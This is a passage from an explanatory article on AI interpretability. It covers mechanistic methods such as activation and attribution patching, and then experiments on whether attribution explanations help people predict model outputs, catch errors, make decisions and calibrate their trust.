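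Someone who wants to know whether a model will stay safe in new situations may need more than attributions. Seet and colleagues argue that plausible explanations for wrong reasons do not make a model any safer. They favour mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's internal parts to try to work out the algorithm it has learned. In the three-unit network for the sickness score, integrated gradients give each symptom +1, but inspecting the units reveals one that is active only when both symptoms are present and subtracts 8 from the score.

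Researchers can test such an account by copying the activity of one internal part from a run on one input into a run on another, then checking whether the output changes as the account predicts. Copying the third unit's activity from the run for a patient with only a fever into the run for the patient with both symptoms raises the score from 2 to 10. In a large network, individual units rarely have such clear roles. Seet and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them.

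Attribution methods still help to decide where to look. Testing every internal part by copying takes one run per part. A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all the effects from one set of gradients:

estimated effect = (activity in the other run − activity in this run) × gradient

For the third unit, this gives (0 − 1) × (−8) = +8, the exact answer. Butler and colleagues cite work by Syed, Rager and Conmy in which attribution patching outperformed an earlier automated search for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. But the estimate can fail where an output is saturated, as gradients do when used to measure the importance of inputs.

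AttnLRP also assigns relevance to internal units. When Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", AttnLRP ranked one unit in layer 17 as highly relevant. The texts that activated this unit most were about cold weather. Achtibat and colleagues switched off this unit and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, and the model then described ice bears as being in a candy store. The intervention is stronger evidence than the relevance scores alone, but it covers only a few chosen prompts.

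Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the units that compute attention within a layer. They switched off random selections of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. The model was more accurate when it kept the heads selected by ProxySPEX than when it kept those selected by a linear surrogate. This shows which heads the model needs for these questions, but not what they do.

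Researchers still cannot fully explain how large models work. Anthropic's interpretability team writes in the introduction to its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally. Seet and colleagues expect superposition to remain an obstacle for any approach that does not address it in the network's design. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team now favours tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for important safety problems.

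Another approach translates a network's internal activity into text. In December 2025 Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer in ordinary language when asked about their own activity. Such answers are easier to read than a list of scores, but they can be plausible without being faithful, like the reasons from Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator.

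## What experiments show about people using explanations

A faithful explanation is of little use if its readers misunderstand it. Researchers have therefore tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do, notice its mistakes, make better decisions with its advice, and trust it when it is right but not when it is wrong. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, someone may predict a model's output exactly and still not notice that it is clearly wrong.

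Early results were encouraging. In the husky study, fewer students trusted the bad classifier after seeing LIME's explanations, and in the 2017 SHAP studies, people's most common answers matched SHAP's scores. Later experiments used stricter comparisons and had more mixed results.

### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, the students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated the test. In a second test, they saw a case with its prediction and predicted the model's output after several words or values had changed, first without an explanation and then with one. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so students could not succeed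 by guessing the true answer.

Without explanations, participants were right 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% of the time on census records, where the model predicted who earned more than $50,000. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Similar typical cases (prototypes) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
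| Step-by-step edits that change the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on census records was statistically significant, and its true size could be from about 2 to 20 points. The estimates for the other methods are just as uncertain, so the experiment can't rule out moderate benefits from them. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test, prototypes also produced a statistically significant gain on altered cases (+9.5 points). That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

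Hase and Bansal did not find the clear advantage that anchors had shown in their inventors' user study. Participants in that earlier study could skip cases they felt unsure about, whereas Hase and Bansal required an answer every time. In one of their examples, the anchor for a positive review was the word "bittersweet", and the students had to predict the output after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", even though the rule no longer applied and so gave them no help.

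The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, although they did not clearly help.

People can predict the output of a very small model more easily. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on New York apartment prices, with 3,800 people recruited online. A linear model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. All of them saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

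In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even people who saw none. One of the eight may have been confusing because it lowered the price for each additional room. Still, a linear model with eight terms is far smaller than most models that researchers call readable. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) cites similar evidence from Lage and colleagues that longer explanations overloaded people.

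### Noticing a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who saw the model's coefficients had the information needed to spot the mistake, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not see them. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, found the same result.

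This was probably because the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, half saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how well this half corrected the price, but again made the others worse at correcting it. The disadvantage was also absent from the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

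The participants were members of the public working with one linear model, and experts might do better. The remedies are easy to implement, though. A program can flag unusual cases, and it can ask for the user's own judgement before showing the model's.

### Finding flaws that nobody has pointed out

Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census data. It was either a generalised additive model, shown with its curves, or boosted trees, shown with SHAP plots. The researchers had planted or identified six common problems. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age.

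| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model used today | 10 of 11 |
| A few misclassified cases are a poor guide to improving the model | 8 of 11 |
| False ages of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features with the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges for working hours | 3 of 11 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, and asked almost directly about the 1994 data. Even so, participants noticed only about two and a half of the six problems on average. They rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

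A readable model can make an error visible, but someone still has to question what it shows. In the pneumonia study, the researchers found the asthma problem because they doubted the curve they saw. This participant saw an equally strange curve and took it as a fact about income.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Participants shown additive-model plots answered factual questions about the plots more accurately than those shown SHAP plots, and found the work less demanding. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the additive-model software, but they had registered the comparison in advance. About half of the participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered their confidence in the model but did not significantly change how ready for use they thought it was.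 About two thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not.

The husky study suggested that explanations can reveal a misleading cue such as snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works when people don't know what to look for. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some classifiers relied on an artificial cue. The researchers warned one of the two groups about possible cues.

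Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three explanations: a SmoothGrad map, a list of the most influential training images, or TCAV scores. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
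|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received the warning and used TCAV rejected the flawed model. Among people who had not been warned, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt, but a 3 is neutral. The task was easier in the husky study because its pictures included two mistakes that pointed to the snow.

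In separate tests on X-rays, saliency maps often highlighted a hospital tag even when the network did not rely on it. They were also poor at revealing a network's reliance on a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm a developer's suspicion about a visible cue if the test images include the cue and the developer generates explanations for the class associated with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues.

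### When methods disagree

A developer who tries several methods on the same prediction often gets conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method per prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Most looked at the top five to ten features and said two methods disagreed if they listed different features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They did not expect the scores to match.

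Krishna and colleagues measured each kind of disagreement for LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, they compared the top five of seven features. Even two random rankings would share 3.6 of the five on average. The methods disagreed much more about the order of the features than about which ones were in the top five. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants.

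For news articles, the researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same position in both lists. This measure is strict, because moving the first word to the end changes the position of every other word. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

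Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Only the second pair accounts for the size of the feature's value. The sickness score produced the same kind of conflict. Occlusion gave each symptom −3, while SHAP with a symptom-free reference gave each +1. A doctor who wants to know how the score would change if the fever went away needs the occlusion value.

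In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. Participants saw some disagreement in 96% of cases. When Kernel SHAP was one of the conflicting methods, they chose it 67% of the time, compared with 7% for gradient × input. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

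When explanations conflict, choosing the more intuitive one favours plausibility over faithfulness, and may hide the surprising behaviour a developer needs to find. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring fidelity.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that different explanation methods agree. This would spare users conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

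### Decisions made with AI advice

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) covered 74 studies in which people worked with AI on tasks such as classifying images or predicting house prices. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, and explanations did not change this. Together they did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

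The apartment experiments fit this pattern. People with a model's help estimated ordinary prices better than people without it, but they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions. Seeing the two-feature model's coefficients did not make them follow it more closely.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies and found that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people have little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. In studies with explanations but no feedback, people working with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above, though the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

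None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result. A negative score also doesn't show that explanations did harm, because the comparison is with the person or the AI working alone, not with the same AI advice without an explanation.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who received the advice without explanations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles had reported an overall positive effect, but this holds mainly when the comparison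 is with people who had no help.

Results from doctors are also mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions using AI predictions, with and without explanations. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) from 79.9% to 82.7%, a small but statistically significant gain. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

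The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate without help, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps accompanied the predictions. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight, about one in six of those reviewed, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

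### Trust and over-reliance

Explanations tend to make people trust AI more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But more trust is an improvement only if it is justified. To find out, researchers have to check separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

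People's stated trust in a model can also differ from how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients reported slightly more confidence in their model's predictions than those with the hidden eight-feature model, but they did not follow the predictions more closely.

In medicine, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation makes doctors trust wrong advice. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which clear and relevant explanations raised clinicians' trust, but explanations that were confusing or poorly suited to the task left it unchanged or lowered it. It also cites Wysocki and colleagues, who found that explanations helped less experienced staff and were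 useful in ambiguous cases, but took extra effort and could reinforce what a clinician already believed.
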